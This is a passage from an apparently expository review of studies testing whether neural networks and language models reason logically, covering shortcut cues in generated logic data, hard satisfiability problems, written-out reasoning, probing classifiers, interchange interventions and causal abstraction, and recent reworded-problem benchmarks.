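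Although any problem can occur in the training data, 560,000 examples are a tiny part of the possible problems, so some kinds may be missing. But each step in SimpleLogic only applies a rule with one to three conditions, and both training sets contain huge numbers of such steps. Geiger and colleagues asked whether training data include every step a learner needs. By that standard, the main shortcoming here is that the data give the final answer without the intermediate ones.

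### Counting the rules instead of applying them

Zhang and colleagues trace the failure to shortcuts they call statistical features, one of which is the number of rules in a problem. In the rules-first data, the query followed in 49.9% of the 6,860 problems with 38 rules and in 92.7% of the 2,322 problems with 80 rules. A program that answered "true" to every problem with 80 rules would therefore be right more than nine times out of ten without reading the rules.

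Like the cues that Evans and colleagues found in random formulas, this cue comes from the logic. Adding a rule can create a new proof but can't undo an old one, because no rule contains "not". So with the adjectives and facts held fixed, a query is more likely to follow when there are more rules. Zhang and colleagues found this pattern in both of their data sets and in problems drawn uniformly from the whole space. The pattern's exact shape differed among these three sources, so a network that relies on it will make errors on problems from a different source.

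To try to remove this cue, they generated ten times as many rules-first problems and kept a subset in which half the queries were true at each number of rules up to 80. Training on this balanced set raised BERT's score on six-step labels-first problems from 57.3% to 68.1%.

The same experiment gives more direct evidence that BERT had been counting rules. On six-step problems, the network trained on the original data scored 95.5% on problems of the original kind and 88.3% on balanced ones. Zhang and colleagues say that only the use of the rule count can explain this drop. However, the network trained on balanced data also scored lower on the balanced problems (94.4%) than on the original kind (97.0%), so the balanced problems are probably a little harder. Allowing for that leaves 4.6 points of the first network's 7.2-point drop to attribute to its use of the rule count.

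A score of 68.1% is still poor, and one reason is that other cues remain. The number of facts predicts the answer too, and so does the average length of the facts and rules. Cues also become stronger in combination:

| Problems in the rules-first data with | Query is true | Data needed to balance them |
|---|---|---|
| 15 facts | 90.8% | 5.5 times as much |
| 15 facts, average length 2.65 to 2.75 | 97.5% | 20 times |
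| 15 facts, average length 2.65 to 2.75, 58 rules | 99.1% | 55.6 times |

The last column follows from the middle one. Of 1,000 problems that fit the third row, about 991 have a true query and nine have a false one. A balanced set of 1,000 needs 500 with a false query, so researchers would have to generate nearly 56 times as many problems and throw most of them away. This calculation covers only one combination of three cues. Zhang and colleagues argue that there are countless others, some too complicated to identify, and that removing them all isn't feasible.

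Their estimate of the effort required assumes that researchers generate problems at random and discard the surplus. Researchers could instead take a problem with a true query and change one rule that the proof needs, creating a matched pair, as Selsam and colleagues did for NeuroSAT. This would weaken many cues at once, including ones that nobody had thought of, though it might introduce new ones.

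### Most random problems are easy

Random problems also tend to be easy. A hard problem forces a solver to guess that some statement is true, follow the consequences, and go back if they lead to a contradiction. Richardson and Sabharwal (2021), in *Pushing the Limits of Rule Reasoning in Transformers through Natural Language Satisfiability*, found that a conventional solver didn't have to guess on the typical problem in Clark and colleagues' data.

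To find harder problems, Richardson and Sabharwal used a well-known fact about satisfiability. A random set of conditions is almost always satisfiable when there are few conditions per variable, and almost never when there are many. In a narrow region in between, about half the sets are satisfiable, and the hardest problems are concentrated there. The number of conditions predicts the answer very well outside this region but hardly at all inside it, so choosing problems from the region also weakens a cue much like Zhang and colleagues' rule count.

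One study translated hard logic problems into rules like those of Clark and colleagues. RoBERTa, trained on the original data, fell from 98.7% on ordinary problems to 59.6% on the hard ones. T5, a larger transformer, fell from 97.5% to 57.7%. Random guessing would score 50%. These networks had clearly not learned to reason with such rules in general. But the hard problems often require trying an assumption and backtracking if it fails, which the training problems rarely required, so the drop is weaker evidence that the networks couldn't follow a simple chain of rules.

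T5 scored higher when it was trained on hard problems. Richardson and Sabharwal trained it on ten-variable problems chosen either at random or from the hard region. The model trained on random problems scored 89.7% on easy problems and 78.7% on hard ones, while the model trained on hard problems scored 92.4% and 86.4%. *Can Transformers Reason in Fragments of Natural Language?* (2022) similarly found an average gap of 25 points on harder problems and attributed it to the simple problems that dominate random data.

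However, training on hard problems did not produce a general method. The best version of T5, which was trained on problems with 5 to 12 variables, scored 80.7% on hard problems with 20 variables but 51.8%, about the same as guessing, on hard problems with 50.

### Do wider training, larger models or written-out steps solve the problem?

BERT was small, had narrow training, and had to answer without writing out intermediate steps. A model without these limits might not fail in the same way.

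The case for relying only on more varied training data is the weakest. Zhang and colleagues trained BERT on both of their sources, but this didn't prepare it for a slight variation on one of them. They tried only one such mixture, so a much greater variety might still work, but they found no sign that adding sources would eventually produce a network that reasons correctly.

Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders*, gave SimpleLogic problems to much larger language models. They used proofs of up to 11 steps, and in a second version they replaced the adjectives with random characters, so that "Batman is kind" might become "Batman is a#d}". They also trained several small models on 40,000 problems of up to seven steps. Each test had 3,600 problems:

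| Model | English words | Random characters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, no training on the task | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, no training on the task | 93% | 65% |
| GPT-4.1, no training on the task | 64% | 65% |
| BERT (base), trained | 71% | 61% |
| BART (base), trained | 74% | 55% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, trained | 73% | 53% |

The trained models' accuracy on English words fell from about 90% on the shallowest problems to about 50% on the deepest. The cues that Zhang and colleagues describe do not easily explain GPT-5's score. A model relying on their strongest example, which predicts the answer 99.1% of the time, would still make about 32 errors in 3,600 problems, and most cues are much weaker. GPT-5 also had no labelled examples to learn this test's statistics from, though SimpleLogic has been public since 2022.

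GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, while GPT-4.1 isn't. The comparison can't separate the effect of these steps from the effects of other differences between the models. Claude's score may have dropped 28 points on random characters because the model relied on the meanings of the words, or because it had trouble copying unusual strings. Roy and colleagues also recorded 0 as the answer to any request that still failed after several attempts, which could have lowered the score.

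In theory, writing out steps should help, because a network that answers at once has only as many rounds of computation as it has layers, while one that writes down its intermediate results can read them back and continue. Pan, Ganesh and colleagues (2024), in *Can Transformers Reason Logically?*, proved that a seven-layer transformer can solve any satisfiability problem up to a chosen size by writing out its guesses, deductions and backtracking. Like Zhang and colleagues' proof, this shows only that a transformer can do this, not that trained transformers do.

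Pan and colleagues therefore also trained transformers on examples of such written-out reasoning. Unlike BERT, these networks could solve problems from sources not used in training, but only if the number of variables had appeared in training. *Beyond In-Distribution Success* (2025) reports a related result on other multi-step tasks. Networks trained only on questions and answers did badly when the type of data changed, even after ten million examples, while those trained on intermediate steps generalised better.

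Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025), in *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, tested existing language models on satisfiability problems with up to ten variables, including some from the hard region. The researchers presented each problem as a restaurant order. A diner is satisfied if the order includes at least one dish they like or leaves out at least one they dislike. The model must find an order that satisfies everyone or report that none exists. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two other models did well on easy problems but scored only about 10% in the hard region. The models also did better when more of the possible orders were correct, as they would if they were partly guessing.

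DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, was more accurate in the hard region than the other models were on easy problems, and its accuracy didn't depend on how many orders were correct. R1 was also nearly perfect on Horn satisfiability, which uses if-then rules much like those of SimpleLogic. Its written steps resembled a search with backtracking, but in the hard region it often correctly reported that a solution existed without finding one.

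*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) reports more pessimistic results. Written-out reasoning deteriorated sharply when the task, length or format of a problem differed from the training data, and using larger models helped only a little. GPT-5's results on SimpleLogic are hard to reconcile with the claim about model size, unless its training included many similar problems. The claim about length has better support. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, likewise found that written-out reasoning let models handle much longer problems but did not remove all their failures.

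Correct answers also can't show that each written step follows from the previous ones, so *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) asks models for proofs that a program can check line by line.

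## What can a model's internal activations show?

A program can check whether each line of a model's proof follows from the earlier lines, but this doesn't show how the model produced the line. The model computes every line in its activations, and the written steps don't necessarily describe that computation. To find out whether the computation follows the logical structure of a problem, researchers have to examine the activations.

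Many researchers start by training a probing classifier to predict some property from the activations, such as whether a noun is in an upward or a downward position. They leave the network's parameters unchanged and test the classifier on activations not used in training. The simplest classifier computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation vector and predicts "downward" if the sum is above zero.

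Even if the classifier scores 95%, the network may not track direction. The activations contain traces of the words in the sentence, and a powerful classifier may learn to work out the direction from those words even if the network never does. Even if the activations do encode the direction, the network may not use it, just as it doesn't need to use the fact that "dogs" is plural to judge whether "all dogs bark" entails "all puppies bark".

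### A running total in nested arithmetic

One way to reduce the first problem is to use a very simple classifier and compare two hypotheses. Veldhoen, Hupkes and Zuidema (2016), in *Diagnostic Classifiers*, did this with a GRU that they had trained to solve sums such as (5 − (2 + 3)). They considered two strategies. A recursive strategy works out each bracket separately and then combines the results, so it has to store unfinished sums. An incremental strategy keeps one running total and stores no unfinished sums. It only has to remember whether to add or subtract the next number, and which of the two applied at the start of each bracket that is still open. The two strategies have different intermediate results:

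| Symbol | Recursive result | Incremental result |
|---|---|---|
| ( | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| − | 5 | 5 |
| ( | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| + | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 |
| ) | 0 | 0 |
| ) | 0 | 0 |

Veldhoen and colleagues trained one linear classifier to predict the recursive results from the GRU's activations after each symbol, and another to predict the incremental results. On 5,000 sums with nine numbers each, the predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the correct incremental results and 0.52 with the recursive ones. The GRU also made larger errors on sums whose brackets all open before any close, such as (1 − (2 − (3 − 4))). We'd expect this from the incremental strategy too, because it requires storing a sign for each open bracket.

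Both classifiers were equally simple, so classifier power alone can't explain why one did so much better. But the GRU may store something else from which the incremental results are easier to derive. Some of the classifiers' errors on the shortest sums were relatively high, which Veldhoen and colleagues took as a sign that the GRU departs from the incremental strategy at some points. They didn't test whether changing the activations changed the answers, so the experiment doesn't establish that the GRU used the running total.

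### Random labels as a control

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, proposed a way to measure how much a classifier can learn by itself. They trained classifiers to predict parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from a language model's activations. They then made a control task by giving every word a random label, so that "dog" might always count as an adverb. A language model has no reason to represent these labels, so a classifier that predicts them must have memorised which label goes with which word. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

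selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a method that scored 94.28% on parts of speech and 74.48% on random labels, a difference, or selectivity, of 19.8 points. A classifier with scores of 93% and 40% would be slightly less accurate, but its selectivity of 53 points would make it better evidence about the activations.

Measuring selectivity can change which conclusion we draw. Hewitt and Liang tested classifiers on ELMo, an early language model. The classifiers predicted parts of speech slightly better from the first layer than from the second, but were much more selective on the second. Linear classifiers were also more selective than multi-layer ones on this task, with similar accuracy.

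Control tasks have been controversial. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task always gives it the same label. The best strategy for the control task is therefore pure memorisation, so the task is a poor match for the real one. *Probing via Prompting* questions whether activations contain no information about the random labels. This doubt is reasonable, since a vector usually identifies its word, and the word determines its label. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) suggests instead measuring how compactly the labels can be encoded given the activations, which penalises a classifier that has to memorise a lot.

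Researchers still use control tasks, but now sometimes design them around a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used classifiers to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written-out reasoning would lead to the right answer. Activations from early in the reasoning did so more often, so a classifier could do well by recognising an activation's position. The control therefore shuffled the labels only among activations at the same position. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, the real classifiers beat the controls by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. If the controls scored close to guessing, as we'd expect, the largest possible gap was about 0.5.

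According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of this kind of research, high selectivity indicates that the activations encode the property. This is slightly too strong, because the classifier may be detecting something that is only correlated with the property. In *Truth as a Trajectory*, Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026) argue that linear classifiers for correct reasoning often rely on surface wording and so fail on new kinds of data. Their own classifier, which uses the changes between layers instead of the activations themselves, did better. But it is an LSTM, which can learn far more by itself than a linear classifier can.

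### Plants, flowers and "not"

Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, combined behavioural tests, probing classifiers and interventions in one study. Their data set, MoNLI, has 2,678 pairs of sentences. They took sentences from SNLI and replaced one noun with a more general or more specific one:

- "The three children are not holding plants" entails "The three children are not holding flowers".
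- "The three children are not holding flowers" does not entail "The three children are not holding plants", so this pair is neutral.

Without "not", the two labels would be swapped. The data set has 1,202 pairs with "not" and 1,476 without. Guessing would score 50%. Geiger and colleagues used only nouns that also occur in SNLI's training data, so unfamiliar words can't explain a failure.

They tested four networks that had trained on SNLI. They then gave the networks further training on some of the pairs with "not" and tested them on others:

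| Network | SNLI | MoNLI without "not" | MoNLI with "not" | SNLI, after further training | New pairs with "not", after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of word vectors | 78.9% | 64.6% | 22.9% | 65.9% | 95.5% |
| LSTM, reading in both directions | 81.6% | 73.2% | 37.9% | 74.6% | 93.5% |
| ESIM | 87.9% | 86.6% | 39.4% | 56.9% | 96.2% |
| BERT | 90.8% | 94.4% | 2.2% | 90.5% | 90.0% |

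Before the further training, BERT got almost every pair with "not" wrong. It had evidently encoded that flowers are plants, but it labeled the sentences as if "not" weren't there. SNLI offered little data to correct this, since only 38 of its training examples have a negation in both sentences. Adding MultiNLI, which has about 18,000 such examples, changed almost nothing, although the correct labels in those examples may rarely depend on replacing a word under "not".

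For the further training, Geiger and colleagues split the data by noun, because with a random split a network could memorise that "plants" followed by "flowers" gets "entailment" when "not" is present. They put words such as "person", "instrument" and "food" in the training set and kept "dog", "building", "ball" and a few others for the test. To succeed, a network had to apply what it had learned about "not" to nouns outside this training set. The test is fair by the standard that Geiger, Karttunen and others proposed in 2019, because the networks had already learned how the test words were related.

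All four networks passed, but the result is weaker than it looks. The network that adds up word vectors scored 95.5% while ignoring word order, so the task doesn't require much composition. Every pair in the further training and in the test contained "not", so a network could succeed by learning that the sentence with the more specific word always follows from the other. The three networks other than BERT lost between 7 and 31 points on SNLI, as they might if they had learned a rule this crude. BERT lost almost nothing, which suggests that what it learned applied more narrowly to sentences with "not". The published scores after further training don't include the pairs without "not", which would have tested this directly. The test was also narrow, since "dog" and "building" account for 152 of its 200 pairs.

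Geiger and colleagues call this behavioural evidence weak, because a network can pass such a test without any particular internal structure. So they wrote down a procedure that solves MoNLI and looked for it inside BERT:

1. Find the relation between the two nouns, that is, whether the second is more general or more specific than the first.
2. If the sentences contain "not", reverse the relation.
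3. Answer "entailment" if the result is "more general", and "neutral" otherwise.

If BERT follows this procedure, it should store the result of the first step somewhere and use it later. Geiger and colleagues considered 36 places, namely the vectors in each of BERT's 12 layers for the first noun, the second noun and a special marker at the start of the input.

Geiger and colleagues trained a small linear classifier at each place to predict the relation between the nouns. Accuracy and selectivity were high everywhere except in the marker's first two layers. This fits the hypothesis but does little to locate the stored relation, because BERT is unlikely to use all 34 copies. The selectivity may also be misleading, because they trained and tested the classifiers on the same examples, many of which share the same nouns. A classifier could memorise one answer for each pair of nouns in the real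 task, whereas the control task apparently gave each example its own random label, which is harder to memorise.

### Swapping activations between sentences

To test whether BERT used the information, Geiger and colleagues ran interchange interventions. These replace a vector that the network computed for one input with the corresponding vector from another input. For example:

1. In one example, "not" applies to "trees" in the premise and "elms" in the hypothesis. The second noun is more specific, so the answer is "entailment".
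2. In another, the nouns are "pugs" and "dogs", so the second noun is more general.
3. While BERT processes the first example, the researchers replace its vector for "elms" in one layer with the vector for "dogs" from the second example.
4. If that vector carries the relation between the nouns, BERT should now compute with "more general". Since "not" reverses this, the answer should change to "neutral".

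If both examples have the same relation, the swap should change nothing. The hypothesis therefore predicts the result of every swap, and holds for a set of examples S if, for every i and j in S:

BERT's answer to i, with the vector from j = the procedure's answer to i, with the relation from j

The procedure predicts that swapping the vector for "pugs" into the example about trees leaves BERT's answer as "entailment", provided that "pugs" was the more specific noun in its own example. If the vector for the second noun carried only the identity of the word, the swap would make the sentences unrelated, and BERT should answer "neutral".

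A partial trial of the 36 places pointed to the second noun's vector in the third layer. Geiger and colleagues then made about seven million swaps there, one for every ordered pair of examples. They looked for groups of examples in which every swap had the predicted result and some swaps changed the answer, and found groups of 98, 63, 47 and 37. If each swap had a random effect, the expected number of groups of more than 20 examples would be less than one hundred-millionth.

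Chance clearly can't explain these groups, but ruling it out shows little, since similar words usually produce similar results. The largest group contains only 13 of the 69 more specific nouns in the data. The vector may also carry something simpler than a relation. "Dogs" and "trees" are broad terms and "pugs" and "elms" are narrow ones, so a vector that recorded only whether the second noun is broad or narrow would give the predicted results. Comparing "dogs" paired with "pugs", where it is the broader noun, and "dogs" paired with "animals", where it is the narrower one, would help separate these explanations.

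Geiger and colleagues conclude that BERT "at least partially" embeds a theory of lexical entailment and negation. "Partially" is appropriate because the four groups contain 245 examples, about 9% of MoNLI. "At least" is appropriate because the search could have missed a lot. They fully tested only one place, and BERT may store the relation in different places for different sentences. It may also use only part of a vector, in which case swapping the whole vector would disturb other information. They also found the groups with a quick approximate method, because finding the largest ones would take too long.

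Researchers have since developed this approach into a general framework called causal abstraction. An algorithm counts as an abstraction of a network if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the matching activations in the network. Researchers usually measure the match with interchange intervention accuracy, the percentage of activation swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

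### Small transformers that chain rules

Researchers can describe a small network's computation in more detail. In *Deductive Logic in Language Models*, Maltoni and Ferrara (2026) trained transformers on problems with five rules, such as "A → B" and "B → C", and a query such as "A → F". The network had to write out the chain of rules starting from A, then output 1 if the chain reached F and 0 if it didn't. A transformer with two layers and one attention head per layer learned this from 3,072 examples and was almost always right on new ones. There are about 469 billion possible problems, so it can't have memorised them.

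The network chains rules by copying. After it writes "A →", its second layer attends to where a rule in the problem begins with A and copies the letter that follows, B. To continue the chain, it attends to where a rule begins with B. On average, more than 99% of the relevant attention went to the expected place. At the end, the network checks whether the last letter of the query occurs at the end of any rule in the chain. This is a clear case of a network whose internal process follows the structure of the problem, although the evidence comes from observing attention and decoding vectors, not from interventions.

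Maltoni and Ferrara also trained networks to output only the final 0 or 1. Even with six layers and 150,000 examples, these networks scored nearly 100% on the training data but did no better than guessing on new problems. In an earlier version of the data, a two-layer network did learn to answer without writing out the chain, but the researchers found that it was counting letters. Every problem with the answer 0 contained one more distinct letter than the problems with the answer 1, so the network could answer without applying the rules.

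A network can also chain steps internally. Maltoni and Ferrara repeated a 2024 experiment by Brinkmann and colleagues, in which a six-layer transformer finds the path from the root of a tree to a given leaf. The network has to compute the whole path before it outputs the first step, because the root may have two branches. It works backwards from the leaf, moving up about one level per layer. For paths longer than six steps, it seems to find several partial paths at once and join them.

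### How language models evaluate "not A or not B"

Small networks like these show what a transformer can learn, which may differ from what a language model does. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. A typical prompt states that A is true, B is false and C = (not A or not B), and asks for the value of C, which the model must give immediately. The data set covers 11 kinds of logical rule, including De Morgan's laws, and some problems need an intermediate step.

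For each prompt, Chen and colleagues made a second version with one fact changed so that the answer flips. In the example, making B true makes C false. They ran the model on the changed prompt, replaced one activation with the corresponding one from the original prompt, and measured how far the answer moved back toward the original. This is known as activation patching. In other experiments, they replaced the activations for a whole part of the prompt with an average.

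They describe four patterns:

- **Stages:** the facts matter most in the early layers, the formula in the middle layers and the question in the late layers. The order was the same when the prompt gave the formula before the facts.
- **Boundaries:** information collects at the last word of each part, such as the "true" in "A is true".
- **Returning to the facts:** the stated truth values continue to affect the answer in later layers, and more so in harder problems. The correlation with difficulty averaged 0.45.
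- **Specialised attention heads:** some heads mark boundaries, some move information within a part of the prompt, and some retrieve the truth values.

The evidence for the specialised heads is strongest in the Qwen3 models. Chen and colleagues replaced the output of 64 heads of each kind with an average and measured the change in the gap between the probabilities of the right and wrong answers. For Qwen3-14B, with the facts first, the results were:

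| Heads replaced | Change in the gap |
|---|---|
| Retrieve truth values | −0.74 |
| Move information | −0.72 |
| Mark boundaries | −0.39 |
| A mixture of all three | −0.81 |
| Heads with none of these roles | +0.04 |

Replacing the mixture reduced accuracy from 94.8% to 53.0%, close to guessing. In Llama, replacing any of the three kinds had about the same effect, and in Mistral, replacing heads with no assigned role also severely impaired performance. So the division of labour among heads is much less certain in those two models.

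Some of the staging follows from how transformers work. The model gives its answer at the last word of the prompt, so whatever it has computed must reach that position by the final layers. Comparing these results with those from a task that needs no logic, such as repeating one of the facts, would show how much of the pattern is specific to reasoning.

Chen and colleagues analysed only prompts that a model answered correctly in both versions. When the facts came first, Qwen3-8B met this standard on 75% of prompts, but Mistral did so on only 35%. A model that guessed would get both versions right 25% of the time, so some of the analysed answers from Mistral and Llama may have been lucky guesses.

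More importantly, the experiments show where information goes but not how the model computes "or" or "not". Each transformer layer also has a part that transforms each word's vector separately, and Chen and colleagues say they don't know what these parts compute. A model could show all four patterns if it retrieved the right facts and then used a memorised answer for each familiar formula.

### Why "valid" and "true" overlap

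Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, studied why a language model might accept an invalid argument because its conclusion is true. They tested ten models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, on 1,280 syllogisms. Half had true conclusions ("some dogs are canines") and half had false ones ("some dogs are cats"). The models judged whether each syllogism was valid in one task and whether the conclusions were true in another.

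For each task, Bertolazzi and colleagues recorded the activations just before the model answered. They subtracted the average activations for "invalid" answers from the average for "valid" ones to get a validity vector, and made a plausibility vector the same way from "true" and "false" answers. Adding or subtracting these vectors in the late layers reversed nearly all of Qwen2.5-32B's answers on the corresponding task.

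The validity and plausibility vectors pointed in similar directions. In Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B, their cosine similarity was about 0.5 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated ones. Two control vectors had similarities to the validity vector between −0.17 and 0.13. One came from judging whether requests were harmless and the other from judging which of two terms was more general. Adding the plausibility vector could also change a judgement of validity, and adding the validity vector could change a judgement of truth.

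Bertolazzi and colleagues then tested whether this overlap predicts bias. They measured bias as how much more accurate a model is, on average, when the conclusion's truth matches the argument's validity than when it doesn't. Bias is 0 if the conclusion's truth makes no difference and 1 if it completely determines the model's answer. Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, a 0.1 increase in similarity went with an increase of about 0.06 in bias (p = 0.017). But the overlap can't be the only cause of bias, because asking models to reason step by step greatly reduced bias and had no significant effect on similarity.

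Finally, they tried to reduce the bias directly. They subtracted the average activation in the plausibility task from the average in the validity task and added 1.5 times the difference to the activations of one layer:

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Bias before | Bias after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 81.6% | 82.2% | 0.348 | 0.072 |
| Qwen3-14B | 86.5% | 96.7% | 0.213 | 0.043 |

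The intervention nearly eliminated the bias, but Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy hardly changed. The intervention must have introduced about as many errors as it removed, so reducing the bias did not make this model much better at logic. Qwen3-14B seems to have improved a lot, but its 96.7% accuracy is identical to its published score for step-by-step reasoning, so the figure may be a copying error.

Part of the overlap may simply arise because the answers "valid" and "true" are close in meaning. The vectors come from the moment before the answer and work only in the late layers, where the model is preparing its next word. The controls rule out a general direction for positive answers, but they leave this explanation open because "harmless" is much further in meaning from "valid" than "true" is. Researchers could test it by having the models answer with arbitrary letters and changing what each letter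 means.

### Eighty-five circuits in one small network

Each of these studies proposes one account of what a network does. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual tests can single out one account. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute "exclusive or". The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit (a subset of its neurons and connections).

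Researchers found 85 circuits in a network that each gave the right answer on every test input when the rest of the network was removed. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logical operation that fits its activations. The circuits had an average of 536 such interpretations each.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that match its steps. Exclusive or has many equivalent formulas, such as these two:

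- (p or q) and not (p and q)
- (p and not q) or (q and not p)

A network that follows the first formula computes "p or q" along the way, while one that follows the second doesn't have to. Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms for exclusive or and found matches for both, 159 altogether, each with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%.

The problem got worse as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, and the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, but only up to about four operations.

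These counts somewhat exaggerate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, and many of the 85 circuits may differ only in a connection that has little effect. The perfect matches for two different algorithms are harder to dismiss, because they mean that even a complete set of successful swaps may not determine which logical steps a network takes.

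Méloux and colleagues discuss several replies, one of which is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it lets us predict and control the network. This defends Bertolazzi and colleagues' vectors well, since they can help reduce bias even if another account fits equally well. But it doesn't help much in determining whether a network follows a particular line of reasoning. Another reply is to choose the simplest circuit, but Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity didn't leave a single candidate. They prefer stricter tests, such as requiring an explanation to account for the neurons it leaves out. Large language models may also have fewer competing explanations than toy networks, but someone would have to show this.

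### Can any network match any algorithm?

Geiger and colleagues swapped whole activation vectors. But a network may spread one piece of information over many neurons that also carry other information. Later researchers therefore trained an alignment map, which converts an activation vector into a new set of numbers. They swapped some of these numbers between inputs, converted the result back into activations, and ran the rest of the network. Most studies use only linear maps, which in effect rotate the vector.

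*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that without this restriction, the method can match any network to any algorithm for the task. The theorem mainly assumes that different inputs always produce different activations, that for every possible answer, each layer has some activation that leads to it, and that the network solves the task.

These assumptions suggest why the result holds. If every input produces distinct activations, a flexible enough map can identify the input from them and compute the algorithm's variable itself. After the swap, it can produce whatever activation makes the remaining layers give the predicted answer. The map then performs the computation that the researchers attribute to the network, just as a powerful probing classifier can learn a task by itself.

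Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice. Their language task was to complete sentences like "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The algorithm had one variable, which recorded the order of the names. With a flexible map, the match was nearly perfect even for untrained language models with random parameters. The method also matched the algorithm to two small trained models that couldn't do the task.

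One reply is that such a map has overfitted. When Sutter and colleagues tested it on names that weren't in its training data, its accuracy was low. They therefore suggest making generalisation to new data central to these studies. Researchers adopted the same remedy for behavioural tests when random splits turned out to be too easy.

A second reply is to keep the linear restriction. In the same experiments, linear maps came close to a perfect match only for the fully trained model. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) adds that no pretrained language model was known to use a non-linear representation of a causal variable, although some small networks do. Sutter and colleagues are sympathetic to this reply but say they can't justify it formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that they too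 can learn part of the task.

*Parasite Features* (2026) found that some linear maps can also produce false matches. They link features that have no causal connection in the network, so that together the features behave like the variable researchers are looking for. With a more flexible map, the gender of a sentence's subject could appear to control whether the verb is singular or plural. A false match doesn't show that the network lacks the variable, because the network may represent it in another way.

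Sutter and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply directly to the interventions by Geiger and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and Bertolazzi and colleagues, because none of them trained a flexible map. But Geiger and colleagues had another kind of freedom, because they searched the results of seven million swaps for groups of examples that fit their hypothesis. They held out nouns when they trained BERT, but not when they looked for these groups. A stricter test would use some of the nouns to predict which other examples belong to a group, and then check the prediction with new swaps.

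## How do current language models fare under stricter tests?

Langedijk and colleagues could remove "not" applied to "or" from their training data and test the effect. Researchers can't do this with a commercial language model because they can't control or fully inspect its training data.

Existing tests may also be contaminated. Most are public, so their questions and answers may be in the training data, and a model could reproduce a memorized answer without inferring it. Many tests are also so easy that they can't distinguish good models from one another. Arkoudas and Batzoglou compared 33 sets of reasoning problems and rated 24 as highly saturated, including SNLI, MultiNLI and the stated-rule problems of Clark and colleagues. Some questions may not even require logic. Jiang and Zhai cite a 2025 experiment in which GPT-3.5 scored higher on two logic tests when prompted to avoid logical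 reasoning.

Researchers have therefore started to generate new problems for each test, reword problems without changing their logic, and ask for proofs that a program can check. The studies below, from December 2025 to October 2026, didn't include the strongest models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, so the low scores they report are for earlier models.

### New problems about people in a line

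Jiang and Zhai's test, from October 2026, uses computer-generated problems about order. In a short one, Amy is in front of Bob, Bob is in front of Cal and Cal is in front of Dan, and the model has to say whether Amy is in front of Dan. The sentences come in random order, and the largest problems have 1,024 people. A model can't have memorised a new problem, although it may have trained on many similar ones.

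Each problem has two versions. The second turns some sentences around, so that "Amy is in front of Bob" becomes "Bob is behind Amy". Random guessing would get half of the answers right, and both versions right a quarter of the time. Jiang and Zhai gave six models 200 problems at each of nine sizes and had them answer "yes" or "no" without writing out any reasoning:

| Model | Original version | Reworded version | Both right | Original, with "left of" and "right of" |
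|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 94.1% | 87.1% | 83.6% | 80.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 93.1% | 89.8% | 85.4% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81.4% | 72.9% | 63.2% | 86.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 75.9% | 71.4% | 59.9% | 79.1% |
| GPT-5-mini (minimal reasoning) | 70.0% | 72.0% | 54.6% | 70.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55.6% | 53.3% | 33.2% | 64.2% |

On the largest problems, GPT-4.1 got 77.5% of the original versions right, but it got both versions right in only 56.8% of the pairs. In nearly a third of the pairs, it got exactly one version right, so its answer depended on wording that makes no logical difference.

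The last column shows how much vocabulary matters. "Left of" follows the same logic as "in front of", but GPT-4.1 scored 22 points lower with "left of" and answered "yes" to 78% of those questions, when "yes" was right for only half. Qwen3.5-27B did better with "left of". It also did well with an invented comparison ("more zorbic than") but scored close to chance on reworded problems with an invented direction ("vorpward of"), even though the prompt explained how to reverse it.

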